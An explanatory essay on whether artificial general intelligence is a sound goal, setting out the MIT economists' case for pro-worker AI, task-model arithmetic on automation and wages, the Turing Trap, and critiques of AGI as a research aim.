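# Artificial general intelligence as a goal, and the case for pro-worker AI

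## AGI as a goal, and what automating or augmenting work means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other leading companies aim to build it. Some economists and AI researchers think this is a bad goal. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argue that the goal pushes the industry toward replacing workers. They want companies to build "pro-worker AI" instead, which makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Their opponents doubt that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will do this and which will replace workers, or fear that governments that try will block large gains in living standards.

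### What the companies say they are building

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Google (2025) describes it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. An earlier paper by Google DeepMind researchers, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), uses almost the same wording but leaves out "cognitive". *A Definition of AGI*, by a large group of mostly academic researchers, instead uses the standard of a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency, which it breaks down into separate mental abilities using a psychological theory of human cognition.

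Only OpenAI's definition measures success by outperforming people at paid work, and it requires a system to do so with a good deal of autonomy. Google's definition requires a machine to match people, and it includes plenty of thinking that nobody pays for. A system that met OpenAI's standard could do most of what employers now pay people to do, but no definition of a capability can establish whether employers would use it that way.

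It is also unclear how much manual work counts toward AGI. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, common definitions moved away from physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of anything a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

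OpenAI's language about AGI has become looser. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the principles he published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter does. The mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, though, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, gives the goal as putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. Six weeks later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed OpenAI's three current goals as an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and that people will still decide what is worth doing. That position is a little hard to reconcile with the charter,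 and with the plan to automate more and more of the research process, which is highly paid work.

Hendrix (2025) notes in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* that experts at Meta and Anthropic quibble with the term "AGI", but that many researchers treat AGI as a goal whether or not they say so.

As of December 2026, AI already does a fair amount of the work these definitions cover. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They operate as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and use other software, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In mathematics, they have solved famous open problems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one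 researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI is less capable at physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

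### Tasks, and who does them

To work out how such machines would affect pay, economists usually start with tasks rather than whole jobs. A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, and a job is a bundle of tasks. An electrician, for example, reads plans, strips and pulls cable, tests circuits and explains the bill.

Automation moves a task from people to machines. Augmentation makes people more capable at their work without taking the task from them. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates the difference with cabling. An electric cable stripper augments electricians by helping them do the same task faster. A robot that installs the cable by itself automates the task.

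A machine is a substitute for a group of workers if employers want less of their labour when the machine gets cheaper or better, and a complement if employers want more. The same machine can be a substitute for some workers and a complement for others. The spinning machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced spinners but raised demand for weavers by making yarn cheap. Then factories mechanised weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century.

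### The task model in numbers

The task model puts these ideas into a form that one can calculate with. Its simplest version uses a Cobb–Douglas production function, which multiplies the contributions of the tasks together. With N equally weighted tasks, and y₁ to y_N for the amount of each, output is

Y = (y₁ × y₂ × … × y_N)^(1/N).

This function has a convenient property: firms spend the same fraction of their costs, 1/N, on every task, whatever the task costs. If the price of one task halves, firms buy twice as much of it. Suppose also that competition leaves no profit beyond what firms pay to workers and to the owners of machines. The money spent on human tasks then goes to workers and the rest to owners, which gives two formulas:

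- labour share = tasks that people perform ÷ all tasks
- wage = labour share × output ÷ number of workers

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital.

A hypothetical economy has 100 workers, 100 tasks and an output of $100,000 a week at constant prices. Workers do 60 of the tasks. The labour share is 60%, so they receive $60,000 a week, or $600 each.

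Suppose firms now automate ten of the tasks people do. People then do 50 of the 100 tasks, and the labour share drops to 50%. If output stayed the same, the wage would fall to $500. To keep the wage from falling below $600, output has to rise by at least 20%, to $120,000, because half of $120,000 is again $60,000.

Output will rise by some amount, since firms automate to cut costs. In a review of the research on automation, Pascual Restrepo separates two effects, a positive productivity effect from lower costs and a negative displacement effect on the workers who lose their tasks. Their relative size depends on how much cheaper the machines are. Suppose machines do the ten tasks at half the cost of people, and the number of workers and the stock of machines stay fixed. Under the production function, output then rises by about 5% and the wage falls to about $525. For wages to break even, the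 machines would have to be between seven and eight times cheaper than people.

The result changes over a longer period because firms build more machines. If they can keep adding machines without the return on them having to rise, the same halving of costs eventually raises the wage to about $690, though the labour share is still only 50%. A falling labour share means that workers' pay is growing more slowly than output per worker, not necessarily that workers are getting poorer.

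New tasks that only people can do raise the labour share. If ten such tasks appear after the automation, people perform 60 of 110 tasks, and the labour share recovers to about 54.5%. It does not return to 60%, because machines still perform the ten automated tasks. Returning to 60% would take 25 new human tasks in total.

| Stage | Human tasks | All tasks | Labour share | Weekly output that keeps the wage at $600 |
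|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 100 | 60% | $100,000 |
| Ten tasks automated | 50 | 100 | 50% | $120,000 |
| Ten new human tasks added | 60 | 110 | 54.5% | $110,000 |
| Twenty-five added instead of ten | 75 | 125 | 60% | $100,000 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this recovery the reinstatement effect. In their model, new tasks in which people have the advantage always raise both the labour share and labour demand.

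With augmentation, people keep their original 60 tasks and become 20% more productive at each. The labour share stays at 60% because no tasks move between people and machines. Output rises by about 12%, and the wage rises with it to about $670. Workers in a single trade may not see the same gain. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that if electricians work faster and the price of cabling falls by more than the amount of cabling rises, electricians earn less.

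The arithmetic depends on firms spending a constant fraction of their budget on each task. If tasks cannot easily substitute for one another, spending shifts from the tasks that machines have made cheaper to those people still do, and the labour share falls by less than the count of automated tasks would imply. The model helps keep track of opposing forces, but it cannot forecast how many tasks AI will take over or create.

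Economists find both forces in the historical record. In American manufacturing, labour's share of value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016, and labour's share of US national income fell from 58% to 52%. Acemoglu and colleagues connect these declines with automation. Yet the US labour share rose over the first eight decades of the twentieth century, when firms were also automating heavily, and they attribute this rise mostly to new expert tasks. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded from industry data that employment had grown more slowly over the three decades before their study because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly.

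### Why scarcity matters

Counting tasks misses much of what determines pay, because some tasks are worth far more than others to the people who do them. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise, the know-how a particular task requires. They distinguish it from skills, which are broad abilities such as dexterity or analytical reasoning that hold their value across many kinds of work. Expertise is narrower, so a new machine can quickly wipe out its value. It commands high pay only when it is both useful and scarce.

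Their example compares school crossing guards with air traffic controllers, who both keep people from being hit by moving vehicles. In the United States, a guard typically earns around $40,000 a year and a controller about $145,000. Children's lives depend on the guard's work, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn it in one to three days. A controller needs two to four years of college-level classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A school short of guards could therefore train teachers, parents or even air traffic controllers to fill in, while an airport short of controllers could not call in crossing guards.

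A tool can therefore cut a worker's pay while leaving the worker in the job. If a future system let anyone guide aircraft after three days of training, people might still sit in the control tower, and flying might be no less safe, but the job's pay would fall closer to a crossing guard's. This is also why workers welcome some labour-saving machines and fight others. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing. They resisted AI, including with a long strike in 2023, because it threatened to make crafting stories, the work studios pay them for, cheap.

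### Who holds which position

Of the three MIT economists, Acemoglu has insisted most strongly that the AGI goal itself is at fault. At a panel that MIT Sloan reported on, he called the ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI". In a *Nature* essay that appeared in French translation as *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d’intelligence artificielle générale* (Acemoglu, 2026), he blames the present course partly on profit and partly on the ideology of a homogeneous group who expect machines to surpass and supplant humanity. He does not reject automation as such. He, Autor and Johnson sort technologies into five kinds and regard only the kind that creates new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. They want public policy to encourage more of it.

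A milder version of this view has wide support. In July 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and other economists published a short statement, "We Must Act Now", which calls for steering AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, the first 200 or so signatories included 16 Nobel laureates, and the list soon grew to nearly 2,000 names, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The statement does not mention AGI, so signing it is not evidence of sharing Acemoglu's opinion of AGI.

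John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected to policymakers steering AI. He wrote that they would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and that he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. The economist Joshua Gans objected more narrowly. He also wants technology to make incomes and wealth more equal, but after reading the MIT economists' paper he still did not know what pro-worker AI was. He and Acemoglu were still arguing in public that autumn, and *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects their exchange over seven questions.

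Margaret Mitchell, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Eryk Salvaggio, whom Hendrix interviewed, approach AGI more from research and ethics than from labour economics. They object that the term is too vague to guide a field. Altman and Pachocki, for OpenAI, say that general AI will make people more capable and prosperous, provided that access is wide and no small group controls it.

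## The argument that aiming at AGI leads to replacing workers

Acemoglu set out his case against AGI in two essays in the summer of 2026. *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* appeared in July in the first issue of The Humanist Review of AI, and "Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence" appeared in *Nature* on 21 August. Huxiu's Chinese translation of the July essay, *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), opens with a summary that gives four reasons why the industry is so keen on automation. Large technology companies already make their money by selling software and advertising. A few of them dominate the market, which makes it hard for newcomers to try anything else. Many people in the industry are attached to the ideal of superhuman machines and AGI, and its leaders generally underrate human skills.

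Business models and concentrated markets would favour automation even if no one were pursuing AGI. So would the expectations that businesses and technology companies have of each other, a further reason that IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) reports from the essay. Businesses plan on the assumption that technology companies will offer them only automation tools, while technology companies build those tools because they assume businesses will mostly want them. Both assumptions then come true, and no one finds out whether a different product would have sold.

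Acemoglu objects to the AGI ideal itself because it makes imitating people the aim. People learn from a handful of examples, by trial and error and by watching each other, while AI models learn from enormous datasets and are very good at finding patterns in them. Because people and AI are so different, he thinks it makes more sense to combine them than to have one copy the other. He draws a comparison with the founders of Apple, where Steve Jobs would have made a serious mistake if he had tried to replace Steve Wozniak's engineering instead of relying on it.

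### From the goal to the product

The goal of AGI can affect jobs only if it changes what people build, and it could do so most directly by defining success. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans. Suppose one team builds a program that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist, and another builds one that helps radiologists find tumours they would have missed. The first program is plainly a step toward AGI. The second may save more lives, but it is not much of a step toward a machine that outperforms radiologists, because a radiologist still does much of the work.

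Researchers then measure progress against the definition. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, describe how often human performance serves as the template. In image classification, researchers wanted to beat human classifiers, and for some tasks they did so in 2015. When OpenAI presented GPT-4, it reported the model's scores on a bar exam, the SAT and other tests written for people. Because a model takes these tests alone, one that was mediocre at them but excellent at catching a lawyer's mistakes would get a poor mark, and its developers would have little progress to report.

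Aiming at AGI also draws money and talent toward it. Acemoglu and colleagues write that ideology does not settle which technologies are feasible, but it does shape where firms, researchers and funding agencies direct their efforts. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Acemoglu said that his real target was AGI through large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, "because that's just sucking all of our energy and all of our resources". This only hurts assistive tools if the resources would otherwise have gone to them. That is plausible for engineers and computing power but less obvious for money, since investors who put billions into AGI might have no interest in software for electricians.

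Acemoglu and his co-authors doubt that AGI is close, but they point out that firms that expect it soon may see little reason to build tools for workers. Suppose a diagnostic tool for nurses costs $10 million to develop and then earns $3 million a year. Over six years it would bring in $18 million, which is a good return. But if managers think a general system will make the tool obsolete after three years, they will expect only $9 million and drop the project. A nurse deciding whether to spend three years on advanced training could reason the same way.

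But the expectation of AGI should also discourage managers from investing in specialised automation software, which a general system would replace just as easily as tools for workers. The expectation puts tools for workers at a disadvantage only when they take longer to pay off. Acemoglu and colleagues worry particularly about this case, where pro-worker products need years of investment while automation products are ready to sell.

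The argument does not depend on AGI being achievable. If the companies fall short, society still loses the useful tools they neglected and whatever jobs they automated along the way. If they succeed, Acemoglu expects something much worse, which he summed up as "Goodbye to democracy, goodbye to shared prosperity, goodbye to jobs", according to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet.

Acemoglu's July essay gives an example of a neglected tool from his own life. In 1997 he developed repetitive strain injuries in both arms and began to dictate to Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the first program to recognise continuous natural speech. It was already close to 95% accurate. He expected dictation software to keep improving with the underlying technology, but by his account the programs available for personal computers today are only slightly better than those of 2000. The story illustrates well how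 an industry can have excellent core technology and still fail to turn it into products. It has little bearing on AGI, though, because Acemoglu blames the stagnation on a series of corporate disasters, starting with the sale of Dragon's maker in 2000 to a Belgian firm that went bankrupt within months. Later owners moved away from consumers toward medical and business customers.

### The Turing Trap

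The best-known version of the argument is in *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022). In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if its answers to questions were indistinguishable from a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that this kind of imitation has been the goal of thousands of researchers and entrepreneurs ever since, and that technologists, businesspeople and policymakers all have too much incentive to pursue it.

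Technologists are drawn to copying human abilities partly because of an old quarrel with philosophers, who kept listing things that computers would never do. Copying people is also a convenient research project. A professor has to find a graduate student a topic that is new, useful and achievable, and a task that people can already do is clearly possible and probably useful.

Managers like automation because it is simple to introduce. They can give one task to a machine, leave the rest of the business unchanged, and measure the result. Labour is one of the largest costs for many companies, and cutting costs is often easier than finding new customers. Many investors also prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

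The clearest example of policy that favors automation is the American tax code, which, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in algorithms to automate their work.

Brynjolfsson thinks all three groups are aiming too low. He imagines the mythical inventor Daedalus building machines 3,500 years ago that could do every job in Greece, including herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics, repairing carts, and chanting over the sick. The Greeks would have lived in leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below today's. Most of the value economies have created since then came from goods and services that did not exist at the time. He also notes that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, which he attributes mainly to technology that made workers more capable.

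The Greek example is a good argument against machines that only copy existing tasks, but a weaker one against AGI. Inventing things is itself economically valuable work, so a system that met OpenAI's definition would presumably be good at it. AI has already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. Brynjolfsson directs his criticism at "human-like" AI and remarks that AGI, taken literally, would include kinds of intelligence that no human has.

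### Why being replaceable costs workers power

The "trap" in Brynjolfsson's title concerns bargaining power more than productivity. Suppose a worker adds $50 an hour to a firm's revenue and nobody else can do her job. The firm loses the full $50 if she leaves, so her pay can settle anywhere up to that amount. Once a machine can do the job equally well for $20 an hour, the firm has no reason to pay her more than $20, even if it never buys the machine.

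Brynjolfsson extends this reasoning from pay to control. For most of history, useful knowledge was in people's heads, so no one could hold more than a tiny fraction of it or sell what someone else knew. Economists who study incomplete contracts, which cannot cover every situation in advance, have shown that owning an asset a business needs gives the owner bargaining power. An expert with indispensable knowledge therefore gets a say in decisions as well as a higher income. A company that turns that knowledge into software can own, transfer and concentrate it.

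A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but the people who lived on their share would no longer be needed for production and would have little leverage if the owners of the machines decided to pay them less. Brynjolfsson defines the "Turing Trap" as an equilibrium in which people without power have no way to improve their outcomes.

This seems to me the most serious part of his argument, because it would hold even if everyone became richer. 

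The argument also assumes that people's political power comes mainly from being economically indispensable, which is not obvious. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet they defend their benefits very effectively by voting. But they have never had to do so in a country where few other people worked.

### When replacing an expert helps everyone else

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote their paper in reply to this argument. They accept that researchers often try to copy human abilities, but deny that this necessarily hurts workers as a group. In their model, a firm needs two tasks in equal amounts, and only one requires a rare skill.

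As a hypothetical example of the model, suppose one driver knows every street in a city and produces $100 a day by navigating and driving. Two other people can drive but not navigate, so they earn $60 a day at something else. Then someone invents a navigation device. All three can now spend the whole day driving, and each produces $140 a day, after allowing for some loss from splitting up the job. The device costs $56 a day per driver, which leaves $84. If competition between firms passes all $84 on to each driver, the two new drivers gain $24 a day each, and the expert, who could previously have earned up to $100, loses up to $16. Their combined daily income rises from at most $220 to $252.

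If all three had known the streets to begin with, the device could have cut their combined pay from as much as $300 to $252, which is the Turing Trap. Firms might not adopt the device, but they could still use the threat of adopting it to bargain wages down. The outcome depends on how many people have the skill that the machine copies, not on the inventor's intentions.

Something similar happened to real taxi drivers. London taxi drivers spent three or four years memorising the city's roads before digital maps made that knowledge available to anyone with a phone. In the United States, about 200,000 people worked as professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times that number drove for Uber alone. But Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the average income from work in 2000 to 55% in 2018.

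This is a strong reply to the idea that copying a human ability is inherently bad for workers, but a weaker defence of AGI, because the two newcomers in the example gain only if driving remains a job for people. A company that aims to outperform humans at most economically valuable work wants to automate the driving too, and driverless taxis are already spreading through American cities.

### Autonomy and central control

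Acemoglu had also criticised the AGI ideal on political grounds, in a paper with scholars from several other fields. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) criticise what they call "actually existing AI", meaning the industry as investors fund it and companies run it. Many of them considered AGI too poorly defined to oppose. They infer a commitment to competing with humans and making machines autonomous from the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, and they think this commitment leads to centralised control.

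They reason that if people judge a system by what it can do without human help, its makers will want to put as many resources as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible. Their example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Microsoft invested $1 billion in a single year through a company with about 150 employees. They calculate that this was roughly as much money per person in charge as the Soviet Union's state planning agency directed in 1975. The comparison is rather loose, because Soviet planners decided what a whole country would produce, while OpenAI's staff were developing a product that customers could refuse to buy.

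Competition has also increased since then. In Conversations with Tyler, Cowen argued that freely available models, which by some accounts are only nine months behind the best private ones, make it hard for any company to concentrate power. Acemoglu put the chance that the makers of the leading models do not end up dominant at roughly 30%, but admitted he was making the number up. He still thought that training one model on all the data anyone can collect was centralising, even if competitors can copy the result. He would prefer more models built for particular fields, and said China has more of these than the United States.

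Gans partly shares this worry. He writes that people at AI companies choose what their models optimise for, so their preferences reach everyone else, sometimes without anyone noticing. But he objects to Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe domains, because he thinks it would leave experimentation to a few. Both fear concentrated control, but they disagree about whether restrictions would reduce it.

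### How much of the industry is building replacements

The argument also depends on the claim that the industry neglects tools for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that "no authoritative estimates exist". They rely on anecdotal evidence that much current AI development focuses on automating tasks and on capabilities in line with AGI. They call their view that firms are not adopting pro-worker tools an "informal assessment".

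Patents provide some useful evidence about whose work inventors have in mind. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb cite Webb, who found that the most common verbs in machine-learning patents include "recognize", "predict" and "detect", and that these verbs are also common in descriptions of tasks that relatively well-paid workers do. This evidence cannot show whether the inventions do the work or help someone else do it.

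Companies' own statements are not much help either. In remarks that the MIT Stone Center republished, Acemoglu complained that companies market AI agents as replacements for humans, but Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Tadepalli (2026) quotes this in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* and suspects that companies say this because it sounds better than admitting that they plan to automate almost all work. A proper estimate would need a large sample of AI products and a record of how customers use each one, since the same language model can help a paralegal or replace her.

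### The goal or the profit motive

Even if the industry does lean toward automation, the goal of AGI may not be the reason. In the nineteenth century, an American undertaker named Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch, reportedly because he believed the local operator was redirecting his customers to her husband, who was also an undertaker. The job of telephone operator, which once employed more than 200,000 Americans, has since almost disappeared. Industrial robots took over much of the welding and painting in factories in the 1990s and 2000s, and according to Acemoglu's own research, wages fell for the workers they competed with. According to Siddarth and colleagues, American automation began to outpace the creation of new work in the mid-1970s, about four decades before OpenAI was founded.

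Acemoglu's recent writing is consistent with this. *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (Acemoglu, 2026) blames digital technology for forty years of rising inequality, most of them before the race to build AGI. In their February paper, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call misaligned incentives a "compelling" explanation for the shortage of pro-worker AI. They only "suspect" that the vision of AGI shapes the course of the technology, and they doubt that the expectation of imminent AGI is the whole explanation.

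They refer readers to *Power and Progress*, a 2023 book by Acemoglu and Johnson, for the history of that vision. *Book review*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, objects that the book's historical examples do not support the claim that out-of-touch technologists invented the wrong things and hurt workers.

Companies seeking profit can still automate in different ways. Acemoglu told Cowen that when Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers brought in robots, they redesigned jobs and created many new tasks, which American carmakers did not do. None of these companies was trying to build AGI, so the difference must have come from something else, such as management or relations with unions.

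The goal of AGI probably most affects how much work companies try to automate at once. A firm that only wants to cut costs starts with tasks where the saving is clear and may stop there. It has little reason to spend billions of dollars on a system meant to do nearly everything. On this reading, ordinary business incentives explain why companies automate, and pursuing AGI widens the range of jobs they can automate. The evidence so far is not enough to quantify either effect.

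### The same models also help workers

Abandoning the goal of AGI might harm workers too. Acemoglu and colleagues say that pro-worker AI is not a fundamentally distinct technology, and several of their examples run on large language models. One is Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers, which has reportedly halved the time its users spend on maintenance reports. In Huxiu's translation of the July essay, Acemoglu says that pro-worker tools can be built with existing models and are easy to develop. If he is right, the companies pursuing AGI have already paid for much of the technology his alternative needs.

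He answers that general models are a poor fit for skilled work. At the panel that MIT Sloan covered, he said that electricians, teachers and plumbers need reliable systems with detailed data from their own fields, and that the appeal of AGI draws attention away from building them. These systems can still use a general model as their foundation. For example, an electrician's tool can start from a language model and add thousands of records of past repairs, but somebody has to collect, check and pay for those records.

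Siddarth and colleagues likewise wrote that the techniques behind modern AI have real uses, and that the danger lay in deploying them to exceed human capabilities as quickly as possible. So the critics' case is stronger against how companies apply general models than against the research that produced them. No one can observe whether researchers who had aimed only to assist people would have developed equally capable models. They might have settled for smaller and more reliable systems, which would have been good enough for many electricians but left them without some of the tools they now use.

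## The argument that AGI is a poor goal for research

AGI could be a bad aim for a scientific field even if it never put anyone out of work. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that pursuing AGI makes it harder for AI researchers to choose worthwhile aims and to tell whether they have reached them. They use "north-star goal" to mean a single distant aim that guides a whole field. The sixteen authors work at universities, non-profit organisations and companies, including Google, which is trying to build AGI.

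### Six traps

They describe six "traps", or bad habits in AI research that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is the *illusion of consensus*, in which people use the same word for different goals without noticing. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by how well machines do people's work, but according to press reports, OpenAI agreed with Microsoft that it would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A very popular product could earn that much without outperforming people at most jobs. In 2026 *Nature* published an essay claiming that AGI had already arrived, and then a reply from three researchers who disagreed. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of the reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, objects that such claims confuse high test scores with flexibility in the real world.

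Vague goals are also bad for experiments, a trap the paper calls *supercharging bad science*. If researchers haven't said what would count as failure, they can present almost any result as progress. In one study, for example, researchers treated a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether people do the same when they imagine things. Vague goals also make it easier to stumble on an interesting result and then present it as confirming a theory.

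*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a choice as purely technical when it is partly ethical or political. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", a mathematical measure proposed by Marcus Hutter and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. It scores an agent on how well it achieves goals across every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments. The formula is precise, but someone had to decide that this kind of success is what matters.

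A *goal lottery* occurs when a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives rather than merit. Neural networks became popular in the 2010s partly because chips that suited them happened to be available. Researchers now compete for top scores on popular tests because high scores bring money and prestige, even when the scores are a poor measure of how useful a system is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think OpenAI's emphasis on economic value has a similar problem, since the most profitable work may not be what science or society most needs.

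The name *generality debt* comes from "technical debt", the extra work that programmers leave for later when they take shortcuts. Researchers who call a system general can put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of the word in machine learning, including the ability to handle many tasks, many types of data, or situations absent from the training data. It also repeats a point about testing from two critics of AGI, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. An engineer can test a medical scanner on the sort of patients it will scan, but no one can write down the normal operating conditions of a machine meant to work in any environment.

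Finally, *normalized exclusion* means leaving users, other disciplines and less wealthy institutions out of decisions about what to build. Even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power of large companies. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives an example of why outside experts matter. A paper in *Nature* claimed that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon criticised the paper for missing systematic errors.

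That laboratory was not an attempt to build AGI, which points to a weakness in the argument. The paper gives plenty of evidence that these habits exist, but much less that pursuing AGI makes them worse. Researchers would probably chase test scores whatever the field's ultimate goal.

### Specific goals, and more of them

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific language. The field should pursue many goals and try many approaches, which would mean spreading computing power more evenly instead of spending most of it on AGI. The people who set the goals should include users, experts from other fields, people affected by the results, and the workers who label training data.

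One reply is that fields often make progress without agreeing on what they are looking for. *Climbing mountains we cannot name* borrows an image from the computer scientist Rosalind Picard, in which scholars at the foot of Everest pick up different rocks and argue over which one is Everest, while the engineers start climbing. In medicine, for example, doctors have never settled on a definition of health, but they have become much better at treating disease.

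The paper partly anticipates this. It does not treat contested ideas as bad in themselves, and it says that disagreement over what privacy means has been useful because the concept can adapt to new circumstances. A vague goal also does little harm if the experiments under it are specific, as they are in medicine but often not in AGI research. A trial of a heart drug, for example, counts heart attacks or deaths rather than trying to measure "health", and the researchers usually choose the measure before they start.

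If the field insists on a unifying goal, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI. It answers the objection of vagueness by pointing to established ways to find out whether a product meets people's needs. Those methods exist for particular products but not for a whole field.

### Making AGI measurable

Another reply is to define AGI better. Google DeepMind's 2023 paper on levels of AGI graded narrow and general systems separately, on a scale from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (outperforming every human). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the scale. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo reached Level 4, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, as narrow systems. No general system had reached that level at the time.

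The company's researchers have since proposed a way to measure progress. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, memory and reasoning. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Testers would give the same private tasks in each faculty to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then work out what percentage of the adults the system beats. An outside body would check the tasks and the results.

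Suppose a system beats 99% of people on each of nine faculties but only 40% on social cognition. Under this framework, a score below the human median on any faculty is a significant weakness, and the system would probably struggle with some real work. Separate scores show this weakness, which the system's average of about 93% would hide.

In principle, this is a good answer to the charge of bad science, because an independent test with a human comparison can show that a developer's claim is wrong. But there are still no good tests for attention, learning, social cognition, or the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Burnell and colleagues also say that their tests cannot replace trials in the setting where a customer will use the system.

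Measuring AGI does not produce agreement about what it is either. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a rival to DeepMind's scale, on which a system counts as AGI if it shows sustained, autonomous self-improvement across diverse tests. A system that beat almost everyone at DeepMind's ten faculties but could not improve itself would not qualify. Choosing between the two scales requires a judgement about what AGI is for, so measurement does not remove the trap of presuming value-neutrality.

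Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that better definitions can help, and praise the 2023 levels of AGI for separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. They still want to drop AGI as a goal, because they think the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.

### No threshold to cross

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, go further and deny that there is an important threshold to measure. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which exploded in a way the Manhattan Project's scientists could not miss and had an immediate effect on the world. They argue that the arrival of AGI would not be obvious and would not have an immediate effect.

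They reject definitions based on AI's effects, such as OpenAI's, as a way to tell when AGI has arrived. Whether a machine can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so testing the machine alone in a laboratory couldn't settle the question. Definitions based on inner workings, such as whether a system truly understands cause and effect, are hard to apply because observers mostly see behaviour. Definitions based on test scores encourage companies to build systems that score well but may not be useful.

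Their economic argument is that diffusion, the spread of a technology through businesses and daily life, takes time. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work before a more capable model raises output, and governments may have to change laws. This took decades with electricity and computing. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. Slow diffusion would also give workers time to move into tasks that machines did not yet do. If this is right, an employer would learn very little about whom to hire from a company's announcement that it had built AGI.

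The argument's weak point is its assumption that AI will not do much of this adjustment itself. An agent that could rewrite a company's software, train its staff and redesign its procedures would remove some of the obstacles. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI. Its author thinks that sounds a lot like AGI.

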